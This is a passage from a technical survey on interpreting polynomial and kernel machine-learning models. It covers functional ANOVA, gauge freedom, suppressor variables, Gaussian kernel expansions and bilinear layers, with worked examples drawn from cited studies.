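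The result for the grade of spondylolisthesis is better supported. Each measurement appears in 486 of the 728 coefficients, or 67%. The terms containing this grade make up 90% of the squared norm, compared with 46% to 61% for each of the other five measurements. The grade's two single-feature coefficients make up 5.8%, about 21 times their share of the 728 coefficients. The grade's importance also makes medical sense, since 150 of the 210 abnormal patients have spondylolisthesis.

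Soto-Larrosa and colleagues leave the stability of these profiles under resampling to future work. It is therefore unknown whether another 207 patients, or other settings with nearly the same cross-validated accuracy, would produce a similar profile.

The reference distribution also matches these patients poorly, because it treats the six measurements as independent. But one of them, pelvic incidence, is by definition the sum of two others, pelvic tilt and sacral slope. The variance shares therefore average over many combinations of measurements that no patient could have.

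### Purifying interactions

Functional ANOVA can also correct the interactions of models that were not built from orthogonal polynomials. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* explains that without some rule, a decomposition could include an arbitrary effect, such as the number of shoes a person owns, and still add up to the right prediction because the highest-order interaction would cancel that effect.

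Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as variation that no smaller set of the features can explain. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The product x1·x2 means "both", and x1 + x2 − x1·x2 means "at least one". In both cases, each feature alone explains a third of the variance and the pure interaction explains the remaining third, even though x1·x2 is written with only an interaction term. The two pure interactions are equal in size and opposite in sign.

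This changed how Lengerich and colleagues read an earlier study, which had suggested that random forests are poor at finding interactions between genetic markers. The study's simulated datasets included an "interaction only" design and a "synergistic" one. After purification, the two designs have equally strong interactions, but the separate effects are three times as large in the synergistic design. Lengerich and colleagues take the results to mean that random forests more readily find interactions between features that also have strong separate effects.

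The purification algorithm works on models whose interactions can be written as tables, such as boosted decision trees. It subtracts each row's weighted average from that row and adds it to the row feature's own effect, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions. In a model of Californian house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

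The weights in those averages come from a data distribution, and Lengerich and colleagues tried several. In models of reoffending risk trained on the COMPAS data, the choice of distribution considerably changed the size of some separate effects. They argue that the true distribution of the data is the correct one, but acknowledge that it is seldom known.

The results of purification also depend on the scale of the output. The product x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm is log(x1) + log(x2), which contains none. An SVM's score and the risk calculated from it can therefore have different interaction shares.

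### When inputs are dependent

Borgonovo et al. (2021) stress that the tidy split of variance into two separate parts and an interaction requires independent inputs and a single distribution. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are each −1 or 1, equally often, with a correlation of −0.5. Since x1² is always 1, the function is

f = 2x1 + 4x2 + 6x1·x2 − 10.5

The average score at a given x1 no longer isolates the effect of x1. When x1 rises from −1 to 1, the term 2x1 adds 4, but x2 falls by 1 on average, which subtracts 4. The average score is the same at both values of x1, so the usual formula gives x1 no separate effect.

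Ferrere and colleagues present the standard fix, which Hooker formulated in 2007. It requires each part to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. The interaction must be uncorrelated with any function of x1 alone or x2 alone, but the parts for x1 and x2 may be correlated with each other. In the example, this gives 2x1, 4x2 and 6(x1·x2 + 0.5), which restores the effect of x1.

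The variances of these parts are 4, 16 and 27, which total 47, but the variance of the score is 39. The difference of −8 comes from the correlation between 2x1 and 4x2. Dividing each part's variance by the variance of the score gives shares that add up to 121%. If the correlation were +0.5, they would add up to 85%. Chastaing et al. (2011), in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, describe the classical Sobol indices as difficult to interpret when inputs are dependent.

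Dependence can also change the shape of the parts. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and take the model x1·x2, which has no squared terms. Its functional ANOVA is

0.5 + 0.4(x1² − 1) + 0.4(x2² − 1) + interaction

The two curves together explain 64% of the variance, because x1·x2 tends to be large when either input is far from zero. With independent inputs they would explain none. Lengerich and colleagues describe functional ANOVA as choosing α and β in (x1 − α)·(x2 − β), but no choice would make the interaction pure here, because moving the origin can't produce the squared terms.

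*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes calculating the parts for real, dependent data as a difficult and open problem. It estimates them with tree ensembles, using Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm (2025). Ferrere and colleagues offer an explicit basis for continuous inputs whose density is never close to zero. They divide each product of Legendre polynomials by the joint density of the features in it. As a result, the parts of a polynomial need not be polynomials, and using the basis requires estimating the densities from data.

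On six real datasets, they used a simple version of this method to approximate neural networks, boosted trees and two kinds of additive model. Single-feature and pairwise parts accounted for at least 85% of the variance in every model's predictions. They present this as a proof of concept and have not yet worked out how accurate the estimates are.

Someone explaining a polynomial kernel model can therefore use either exact shares for an independent population that may not exist or estimated shares for the real one. In the spine data, the exact shares cover patients whose pelvic incidence differs from the sum of its two components. Estimated shares would avoid such patients, but the density condition fails because pelvic incidence equals that sum exactly in every real patient. Removing one of the three measurements before training would be simpler.

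## Correlated and redundant inputs

In the spine data, pelvic incidence is the sum of pelvic tilt and sacral slope, so adding 5 to the coefficient of pelvic incidence and subtracting 5 from each of the other two coefficients leaves every patient's score unchanged. When inputs are exactly or nearly linearly dependent like this, the data don't determine some of the coefficients, so their values depend on the kernel and its penalty.

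### Yes-or-no inputs

Let x1 be 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, x1 and x1² are the same for every patient. The expressions 3x1² + 2x1, 5x1 and 100x1² − 95x1 all add 5 to a smoker's score and nothing to a non-smoker's, so only the sum of the two coefficients, 5, is meaningful.

A polynomial kernel still produces two coefficients. Each one is the constant κ times a weighted sum of the monomial's values at the support vectors. These sums are equal for x1 and x1², so the coefficients can differ only through κ. At degree 2 with γ = 1, κ is 1 for x1² and 2c for x1, which gives

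coefficient of x1² : coefficient of x1 = 1 : 2c

The data affect the total contribution of a two-valued input, but only the kernel constant c determines how that total is split between the x1² and x1 terms. If smoking adds 6 to the score, the expansion contains 2x1² + 4x1 when c = 1 and 5x1² + x1 when c = 0.1. A reader might conclude from the second expansion that smoking has a strongly curved effect, which is impossible for an input with only two values.

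Interactions split in the same way at degree 3. If x1 and x2 are both 0 or 1, then x1·x2, x1²·x2 and x1·x2² are equal for every patient. With c = γ = 1, their κ values are 6, 3 and 3, so an interaction with a total κ of 12 is split across three terms, and the largest has only half of it. Adding up the coefficients of identical monomials before ranking them fixes this. If all the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1, and every function of such inputs has exactly one polynomial of that form.

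The number of distinct values an input takes limits the degree of the polynomial it can support. Kekatos and Giannakis note that least squares can determine all the coefficients of a degree-P polynomial if there are enough cases and each input takes at least P + 1 distinct values. A genetic marker coded 0, 1 or 2 can have a squared term but not a separate cubic term, because x³ = 3x² − 2x at all three values.

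### One-hot coding and gauge freedom

With one-hot coding, exactly one category column is 1 in each case, so the columns always add up to 1 and are redundant with the constant. *GaugeFixer*, a paper on software for models of DNA and protein sequences, has a minimal example with two categories, A and B. A constant of 0 with coefficients of 0 for A and 2 for B gives scores of 0 and 2, as does a constant of 1 with coefficients of −1 for A and 1 for B.

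In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the physicists' term "gauge freedom" for a change in the parameters that leaves every prediction unchanged. Fixing the gauge means adding a rule that selects one set of parameter values. One such rule requires the coefficients at each position to average zero, and another defines every effect relative to a chosen reference sequence.

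With a polynomial kernel, this redundancy can produce interactions that mean nothing. Suppose a blood test x2 is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones at two clinics, and the training set has one ill and one healthy patient from each clinic. The kernel (1 + x·z)² with signed weights of +1 and −1 gives

f = 8x2 + 4xA·x2 + 4xB·x2

where xA and xB are the one-hot columns for the clinics. Every patient belongs to exactly one clinic, so f is just 12x2. The test works identically at both clinics, yet the list contains two interactions between test and clinic. The penalty explains why. The squared feature-space weights add up to 48 for this list and to 72 for the single term 12x2.

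Any squared penalty on all the parameters fixes the gauge in this way, as *Fast pseudolikelihood maximization for direct-coupling analysis of protein structure* (2014) showed for models of protein sequences. Posfai and colleagues warn that the penalty also changes the model's predictions. Rewriting a fitted model in another gauge leaves its predictions unchanged, so an analyst can train the model in one gauge and interpret it in another.

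The choice of gauge matters when ranking interactions by size. An interaction's size is often measured as the square root of the sum of its squared parameters, and *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019) points out that this number generally changes with the gauge.

Posfai and colleagues fitted a pairwise model to measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in GB1, a protein that binds to an antibody. The model has 2,481 parameters, but their formula gives 238 gauge freedoms, or independent ways to change the parameters without changing the predictions. Only 2,243 independent quantities therefore affect the predictions.

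The share of the natural sequence's score attributed to pairs depends on the gauge. The natural sequence scores 4.47 above the average of all sequences on a logarithmic scale of binding. When that average is the reference, single positions account for 2.32 of the difference and pairs for 2.15, almost half. When the natural sequence is the reference, its score is the constant and all its single and pairwise terms are zero.

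Posfai and colleagues use this freedom to explore the model. They also average over only sequences with the amino acid glycine at position 41. In that gauge, the largest pairwise terms all involve replacing the glycine, and they roughly cancel the separate effects of mutations elsewhere. This is probably because losing the glycine nearly eliminates binding, so other mutations can't reduce it much further.

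### More monomials than training points

The competing lists so far have given the same output for every possible input. When a model has more monomials than training points, lists can give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on other inputs.

The running example has two training points, (2,1) and (1,−1), and five monomials besides the constant. Each function below equals +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The penalty column lists the sum of squared feature-space weights under the kernel (1 + x·z)².

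| Function | Score at (0,2) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 − 3 | −3.00 | 2.00 |
| x2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| ⅔x1² − 5/3 | −1.67 | 0.44 |
| ⅔x1·x2 − ⅓ | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| The SVM, which uses four monomials | −0.30 | 0.11 |

One of these functions does not depend on x2, another does not depend on x1, and a third consists of an interaction alone. The SVM selects the mixture with the smallest penalty. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is lower for several small weights than for one large weight, so the fit spreads the effect over every monomial that differs between the two points.

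The function that uses only x1² and the one that uses only x1·x2 need the same coefficient, ⅔, because both monomials change by 3 between the points. But the penalty on the interaction is half as large, because its κ is 2. Agrawal, Trippe and colleagues (2019), in *The Kernel Interaction Trick*, describe this preference in Bayesian terms. Using the kernel (1 + x·z)² amounts to giving interaction coefficients a prior variance of 2 and coefficients of squares a prior variance of 1.

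They also show how to change that assumption by adding simple kernels. Adding (x1z1)² + (x2z2)² to the kernel doubles κ for the squares and leaves the other terms unchanged. In the running example, the coefficient of x1² rises from 3 to 6, which equals the coefficient of x1·x2. The new coefficients still reflect an assumption, but one that no longer favours interactions over squares.

### Two inputs that nearly agree

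Correlated inputs fall between exact redundancy and a shortage of data. Suppose x1 and x2 are two readings of the same blood pressure, taken minutes apart and rescaled. The positive training point is (2, 2.1) and the negative one is (1, 0.9). With the kernel (1 + x·z)² and signed weights of +1 and −1, the model is

f = 3x1² + 6.6x1·x2 + 3.6x2² + 2x1 + 2.4x2 − 40.3

The largest coefficient is on x1·x2, the interaction between two readings of the same quantity. Training on x1 alone gives 3x1² + 2x1 plus a constant. When x2 is included, the kernel splits the quadratic term among x1², x1·x2 and x2² in a ratio of roughly 1:2:1.

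A model without any interaction would do just as well on these patients. Replacing 6.6x1·x2 with 3.3x1² + 3.3x2² changes the score by 3.3(x1 − x2)². If the two readings never differ by more than 0.1, the change is at most 0.033, while the scores of the two training points differ by 48.6. Training with this kernel doesn't produce the model without an interaction because the replacement doubles the penalty on the degree-2 terms, from 43.7 to 87.3.

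The effect grows with the number of near-copies. With m identical inputs, interaction terms account for (m − 1)/m of the total degree-2 coefficient, which is 90% for ten copies. A dataset with many versions of one measurement can therefore appear to contain many interactions when the model only describes a curve in that measurement.

The model still computes these interaction terms, and they matter if the two readings differ. For example, if a hospital records a missing second reading as 0, the model without the interaction scores 29.7 higher than the original at (3,0). If the readings always agree, a reader can pool the three degree-2 coefficients into one curve with a coefficient of 13.2 without losing anything.

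### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables help a model only by cancelling noise in other inputs. When a model includes them, its coefficients can mislead a reader even if the data determine those coefficients well.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example in which the suppressor, x2, gets twice the weight of the informative input, x1. Two classes differ in their average x1 but not in x2, so x2 has no information about the class. The noise in x1 is negatively correlated with x2. The class has a correlation of 0.83 with x1 and 0.04 with x2, but 0.92 with x1 + 2x2, the combination used by the best linear classifier.

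*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives a formula for this weight. If the noise in x1 has standard deviation s1, the suppressor has standard deviation s2, and their correlation is ρ, the best linear classifier has

w2/w1 = −ρ·s1/s2

In Haufe and colleagues' example, ρ is about −0.77 and s1/s2 is about 2.6, which gives the ratio of 2. A suppressor's weight therefore depends on the noise correlation and the units, not on any association with the class.

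A polynomial model can also turn a suppressor into an interaction. Take the earlier inputs x1 = s + d (signal plus disturbance) and x2 = d, with s and d independent. If the target is s², the correct polynomial is

(x1 − x2)² = x1² − 2x1·x2 + x2²

The interaction has the largest coefficient, although the target depends only on s, not on x2. More data would not change these coefficients.

The contributions correctly describe what the fitted model computes, and the suppressor does matter to its predictions, as the rise from 0.83 to 0.92 shows. But when suppressors are present, the contributions can't establish which inputs are related to the target in the world, or answer any causal question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives two consequences. A counterfactual explanation might recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the score but not the real outcome. And if an auditor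 finds that a model gives weight to a protected attribute, the model may only be removing that attribute's influence from other inputs.

Switching from coefficients to another common importance measure seldom helps. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* shows analytically that, for a linear model with a suppressor, permutation importance, partial dependence, integrated gradients, LIME, and both interventional and conditional SHAP assign the suppressor nonzero importance. The remedy from Haufe and colleagues, which uses each feature's covariance with the model's output, assigns it exactly zero. The paper attributes such successes to the use of the data's correlation structure, but that is not sufficient, since conditional SHAP uses it too.

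The covariance remedy extends to polynomials because Haufe and colleagues allow inputs that are nonlinear functions of the measurements, so one can compute the covariance of each monomial with the output. In the example with s², if s and d are distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance is positive for x1² and zero for x1·x2 and x2². These covariances correctly describe how the monomials relate to the target, but they no longer describe the model. A monomial that has a coefficient of zero in the model can also have a large covariance with the output.

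Leaving out products of inputs loses information. In 2026, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* interpreted kernel ridge regression on brain scans by computing how each connection between brain regions covaries with the output. For a model such as x1·x2, where the inputs are independent and have mean zero, each input has zero covariance with the output, so this procedure would miss both inputs.

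Haufe and colleagues tested how well the covariance recovers a signal's pattern on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels each. A distractor supplied 60% of the measured activity and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalized logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalizing the weights' absolute values raised the correlation to 0.65, and penalizing their squares raised it to 0.76, while the covariance patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Penalties evidently bring the weights closer to the signal's pattern, but the weights still don't reproduce it.

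These results come from linear problems deliberately designed to include suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found that many popular methods credit suppressors, but it notes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. For nonlinear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation around one case and then applies a similar correction to its weights. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal gave less credit to irrelevant inputs than other methods did.

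### Sparsity, hierarchy and resampling

A sparse model has few non-zero coefficients. The usual way to get one is the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. Kekatos and Giannakis prove that, for uniformly distributed inputs, the number of cases needed to recover a sparse quadratic model grows roughly with the number of non-zero terms and only slowly with the number of inputs.

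That guarantee does not extend to duplicated inputs. For a 0/1 input, the expressions 5x1, 5x1² and 2x1 + 3x1² give the same predictions, and the absolute coefficients in each add up to 5. The lasso therefore scores them equally, and the result depends on the details of the software. When two inputs are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and a new sample could reverse which one it keeps.

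Hierarchy constraints enforce the marginality principle by allowing an interaction only if both of its features also have their own terms in the model. This removes many candidates, but it also excludes a model that consists of x1·x2 alone, and which models it excludes depends on the choice of origin.

Resampling means refitting the model on many random samples of the data and checking which coefficients persist. It can reveal a coefficient that depends on a few unusual cases. But it can't reveal the 1:2c split for a 0/1 input, because the kernel imposes the same split in every sample. The interaction between the two blood pressure readings would persist for the same reason.

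Suppressors can pass the test as well. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, one corner of the channel grid contained no signal but received large weights. Those weights were highly stable across the 100 datasets and would have counted as statistically significant. Overall, though, the weights varied much more than the covariance patterns did. Haufe and colleagues also report that, in practice, recordings of one person in one session often give considerably different weights.

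### The kernel interaction trick

A Bayesian model gives each coefficient a range of plausible values, called its posterior distribution, instead of a single number. Computing these distributions by listing every interaction would be slow with many inputs. Agrawal and colleagues avoid the list by computing each coefficient from a few values of the fitted function.

For a quadratic function g of two inputs, half the difference between g(1,0) and g(−1,0) is the coefficient of x1. The coefficient of x1·x2 is

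g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)

In the running example this is 1.5 + 8.5 + 9.5 − 13.5 = 6, as it should be. (The formula that Agrawal and colleagues print for the interaction adds the coefficient of x1² by mistake and would give 9.)

The trick works because, once the prior's settings are fixed, a kernel model with normally distributed noise has a joint normal posterior for its values at any set of input points. A sum or difference of those values is then also normal, so each coefficient has a mean and a standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues account for uncertainty about the settings by averaging over many samples of them. The computation per sample grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but with the cube of the number of cases.

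If we use the prior that corresponds to (1 + x·z)² and treat the labels +1 and −1 in the running example as exact measurements, the interaction coefficient has a posterior mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.93, down from a prior value of 1.41. It is the largest coefficient in this model, but zero is still a plausible value for it.

The posterior also shows redundancy. With the same prior and unlimited data on a 0/1 input, the sum of the coefficients of x1 and x1² becomes certain, but each coefficient keeps a standard deviation of 0.82. The familiar 2:1 split would look like a finding to an analyst who saw only the posterior means. For a suppressor, by contrast, more data narrows the posterior around a nonzero weight.

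Agrawal and colleagues give each input its own scale so that they can find a few real interactions among many candidates. The prior spread of an interaction is proportional to the product of its two inputs' scales, so large interactions are likely only between inputs that matter. They count a coefficient as found if its posterior mean is more than 2.59 standard deviations from zero.

In 36 simulated datasets with 50 to 200 cases and 50 to 500 inputs, five inputs and their ten interactions had real effects. The Bayesian model selected fewer false effects on average than the lasso on all pairs of inputs and a hierarchical lasso, and it estimated the coefficients more accurately on most of the datasets.

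Two further tests used real inputs. One took highly correlated measurements of residential buildings and simulated an outcome with ten true interactions. The other predicted the fuel economy of 398 cars from six measurements plus 100 or 200 columns of random noise, so any interaction involving a noise column was false.

| Method | Buildings: true interactions found | Buildings: false interactions | Cars, 100 noise columns: false interactions | Cars, 200 noise columns: false interactions |
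|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso on all pairs | 3 of 10 | 21 | 99 | 78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 3 of 10 | 18 | 2 | 38 |

On the car data, the Bayesian model kept only one interaction, between weight and horsepower, with or without the noise columns. The building test is more relevant to correlated inputs because 20 combinations of the measurements captured over 99% of their variance. In that test, the model avoided false interactions but missed seven of the ten real ones, so the absence of an interaction from its results is weak evidence that the interaction doesn't exist.

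The comparison also favours the Bayesian model in two respects. First, the simulated effects were few and hierarchical, as its prior assumes. Second, the lasso penalties were chosen by cross-validation for predictive accuracy, which often lets in extra terms, whereas the Bayesian model used a strict threshold. A stricter lasso penalty would probably have produced fewer false interactions, but it might also have removed some true ones.

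## Polynomial expansions of models that are not polynomials

Most kernel models and neural networks are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate one. The polynomial's coefficients describe the model only to within the approximation error, and only for the inputs on which someone has measured that error.

### The series of the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel compares two points by the squared distance between them:

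k(x,z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

A small γ makes the kernel wide, so that distant points still count as similar. Multiplying out the squared distance splits the kernel into three factors,

k(x,z) = exp(−γ‖x‖²) · exp(−γ‖z‖²) · exp(2γ x·z)

and the last factor has the series

exp(2γ x·z) = 1 + 2γ(x·z) + (2γ)²(x·z)²/2 + (2γ)³(x·z)³/6 + …

Each power of x·z is a polynomial kernel with c = 0, so it expands into monomials. The series is infinite, and truncating it works well only if 2γ x·z is small. For the training point (2,1) compared with itself, x·z is 5 and the true kernel value is 1. Truncating at degree 2 gives 0.9998 for γ = 0.01 but 0.24 for γ = 0.4.

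A very wide Gaussian kernel gives an almost linear model. As γ shrinks, the SVM for the two training points of the running example, (2,1) and (1,−1), approaches

0.4x1 + 0.8x2 − 0.6

At (0,2) this function equals 1. The SVM itself gives 0.95 there with γ = 0.01, 0.61 with γ = 0.1 and 0.007 with γ = 1 (if C is large enough). All of these models give exactly +1 and −1 at the training points, so checking the approximation on the training data would reveal no error for any of them.

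### When dropping the higher interactions fails

Van Belle and colleagues' plots, which are exact for polynomial kernels of degree 2, can also approximate a Gaussian SVM. Here the kernel is a product of one factor per feature, ep = exp(−γ(xp − zp)²). Writing each factor as 1 + (ep − 1) and multiplying out gives

k(x,z) = 1 + Σ(ep − 1) + Σ(ep − 1)(eq − 1) + remainder

Each term in the first sum is a curve in one feature, and each term in the second is a surface over a pair of features. With three inputs, the remainder is (e1 − 1)(e2 − 1)(e3 − 1).

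Suppose two points differ by 1 in each of three inputs. With γ = 1/128, each bracket is about −0.008 and the remainder is less than a millionth in magnitude. With γ = 2, each bracket is −0.86 and the remainder is −0.65, so the kernel value is 0.002, but leaving out the remainder gives 0.65.

Van Belle and colleagues dropped the remainder from several fitted SVMs and counted how many training cases kept their class.

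| Data | γ | C | Cases that keep their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles, first model | 2 | 0.00001 | 41% |
| Checkerboard | 1/16 | 100,000 | 56% |
| Iris flowers | 1/32 | 100 | 98% |
| Two overlapping groups | 1/64 | 100 | 100% |
| Diabetes | 1/128 | 1 | 100% |

The first SVM for the two circles classified every case correctly, but the terms shown in its plots classified cases less accurately than guessing. Many other settings had similar cross-validated accuracy, so Van Belle and colleagues looked for the widest kernel that kept at least 95% of the best performance, which gave γ = 1/128 and C = 10. The new SVM also classified every case correctly, and its remainder was small enough to ignore. The new plots explain only the new SVM, and they show an interaction between x1 and x2 that was not needed with the polynomial kernel of degree 2.

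In the first SVM, the remainder was supposed to hold three-way effects, but its correlation with the interaction between x1 and x2 was −0.993, probably because of the product form. With a narrow kernel, e3 is close to 0 for most pairs of points, so e3 − 1 is close to −1 and the remainder is close to −(e1 − 1)(e2 − 1). The irrelevant third input produces a large interaction surface and a large remainder that almost cancel, but the plots show only the surface.

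The same pattern appeared on a "Swiss roll", in which the classes wind around each other. The interaction between x1 and the irrelevant x3 had a correlation of −0.965 with the separate effect of x1. Widening the kernel did not solve the problem this time, because the winding boundary needs a narrow kernel. Van Belle and colleagues suggest removing x3 before training, which leaves two inputs and no remainder.

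A wide kernel alone doesn't guarantee a small remainder. The checkerboard SVM had a fairly wide kernel but a C of 100,000, which allows very large dual weights. Small remainders from individual comparisons can then add up to a large total, and in this SVM the total was much larger than the score. No other setting gave a better approximation.

The SVM and its plots were both 78% accurate on the diabetes data, which has seven measurements per woman. The interactions were weak, so the model was close to a sum of single-feature curves. Before interpreting any such plot, Van Belle and colleagues compare the scores with and without the remainder and check the remainder's range. This is a stricter test than counting class changes, because a score can change a lot without changing sign.

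### Training on a shortened series

One can also shorten the series before training. Sitnik and Kopriva (2022), in *Clustering and Classification of Low-Dimensional Data in Explicit Feature Map Domain*, did this for images of liver tissue taken during cancer surgery. Their classifiers label each pixel as cancerous or not from its red, green and blue values. The 58 training images contain about 83 million pixels, too many to train an ordinary kernel SVM in one batch. With three inputs, the series up to degree 2 has ten terms, so a linear classifier on those terms has only 11 coefficients.

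The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on cancerous and non-cancerous pixels, for 24 test images from other patients.

| Inputs to the linear SVM | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 69.1% |
| Polynomial terms up to degree 2 | 71.6% |
| Polynomial terms up to degree 4 | 74.3% |
| Gaussian terms up to degree 2 | 77.1% |
| Gaussian terms up to degree 3 | 76.3% |

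DeepLabV3+, a deep network with about 12.6 million parameters, reached 88.5%. A majority vote among 58 linear SVMs, each trained on the plain colours of one image, reached 75.6%, so voting also achieved most of the gain without any added terms.

The coefficients describe these classifiers exactly, because Sitnik and Kopriva trained them with the shortened series as the kernel, but they do not describe a Gaussian SVM. The best classifier used γ = 2, and for two white pixels the series up to degree 2 then gives a kernel value of 0.0005, while the Gaussian kernel gives 1. Adding the degree-3 terms brought the series closer to the Gaussian kernel but made the classifier slightly less accurate.

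Sitnik and Kopriva argue that the terms stay interpretable because each is a known function of the original colours. That is less straightforward for the Gaussian terms, which keep the factor exp(−γ‖x‖²). The "red times green" term therefore also changes with blue. Their worked explanation uses the degree-2 polynomial terms, which avoid this problem. In one patch of 10,000 pixels, the red-green and green-blue products made important contributions, which they attribute to the mixed colours of the stained tissue. (The map that they print for this kernel divides single colours by √2 where it should multiply by √2.)

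### Polynomials for kernel principal components

Kernel principal component analysis summarises unlabelled data by finding the directions in the kernel's feature space along which the data vary most. Each component is a weighted sum of kernel comparisons with the training points, so it is as hard to read as the dual form of an SVM. *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) describes such components with a few monomials.

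Spofe lists the candidate monomials and creates a "knockoff" of each, an artificial copy that behaves like the original but has no connection of its own to the component. A monomial scores highly if it predicts the component much better than its knockoff does. Spofe adds up the scores over many components, giving more weight to components with more variance, and keeps the top monomials. The method is meant to identify relevant terms, so their exact coefficients matter less.

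Zhang and Xiong prove a two-part bound on the approximation error for a single component. The first part is the error of the best polynomial with the allowed number of terms, and the second comes from choosing and estimating the terms with limited data. More data shrinks only the second part. If a few monomials can't reproduce a component's shape, the first part stays large, and the theorem doesn't quantify it.

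(The second part also looks too small as printed. It contains the factor √q, where q is the permitted rate of false selections, so it would vanish as q approaches zero. In the proof, the errors from omitted terms and from estimated coefficients have no such factor.)

The experiments mostly measure how well the selected terms predict a separate outcome. On web search data with 25 variables, a random forest was 53.1% accurate with 100 monomials, 52.1% with components from the same kernel, and 52.8% with the original variables. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On particle physics data, accuracy rose from 65% with 10 terms to 75% with 150, almost half of the 325 candidates. Accurate predictions don't establish that the monomials reproduce the kernel components, and Zhang and Xiong check this by eye.

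### A linear reading of a kernel model

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, go further and replace the kernel model with a weighted sum of the original features, without squares or products. They approximate the kernel matrix K, which holds the kernel value for every pair of training points, by the closest matrix that a linear model in those features could produce. Their diagnostic, called "kernel accounted for" (KAF), is

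KAF = (sum of squared entries of the approximation) / (sum of squared entries of K)

If no training point's features are a weighted sum of the others', which requires at least as many features as training points, KAF is 1 and the linear form reproduces every training prediction. The running example meets this condition, with two features and two points. Its scores are 18.5 at (2,1) and −18.5 at (1,−1), and the linear function 18.5x2 matches both. At (0,2), however, the linear function gives 37 and the original model gives −5.5. A reader of the linear form would also conclude that x1 has no effect.

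Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that new cases can get different predictions even when KAF is 1. They show this by predicting the sugar content of apples from measurements at 256 wavelengths. On the 119 training apples, the Gaussian kernel model and its linear form had identical errors. On the remaining apples, the kernel model was more often better.

The second application, which has more cases than features, predicts Crohn's disease from 48 groups of gut bacteria in 975 people. The median KAF was 0.749.

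| Model | Error rate, training | Error rate, test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Linear approximation of the kernel | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The linear form captured about three quarters of the kernel matrix (KAF = 0.749), but it made about six times as many training errors as the kernel model. The remaining quarter evidently contained much of what distinguished the kernel model. The linear form's error rates are close to those of ordinary logistic regression, and its coefficients look like shrunken logistic regression coefficients. They also varied less between samples than the regression's, which may be a good reason to use the linear form as a model in its own right.

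### Bilinear layers

In a neural network, an ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so isn't a polynomial. A bilinear layer has no such function. Each of its units multiplies two weighted sums together:

(w·x)·(v·x)

This is exactly quadratic in the inputs. If the weighted sums may include constants, a single unit can represent the whole running example except its constant:

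f(x) = (3x1 + 2)·(x1 + 2x2) − 13.5

Multiplying this out gives back 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) collect the products of the two sets of weights in an interaction matrix. For the degree-2 part of the example, w is (3,0), v is (1,2) and the matrix is [3 6; 0 0]. Only the total coefficient of x1·x2 affects the output, so they split it evenly between the two off-diagonal entries. The result is [3 3; 3 0], the same matrix that Vinge and McKelvey's method gives for the SVM.

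For an output that combines several units, the matrices add up with the output's weights. Pearce and colleagues then write the total as a sum of squares using its eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each eigenvector vi has an eigenvalue λi, and the output is Σ λi(vi·x)². In the example this gives

4.85·(0.85x1 + 0.53x2)² − 1.85·(0.53x1 − 0.85x2)²

At (2,1) the first square contributes 24.07 and the second −0.07, which add up to 24, as the monomials do. The eigenvectors don't interact, so a reader can consider them one at a time. But each one mixes the original features, and the eigenvalues depend on the features' units. If the recorded values of x1 double, the ratio of the two eigenvalues falls from 2.6 to 1.6, even though the function is the same.

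Eigenvectors suit images better than lists of monomials. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels, which give 307,720 squares and products, but an eigenvector can be drawn as a single picture. Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Because the response is squared, an image scores equally high whether it matches the picture or its negative.

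The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Keeping only a handful per digit is again an approximation, and it lowered accuracy by about 0.01% on images like those in the test set. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of this and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

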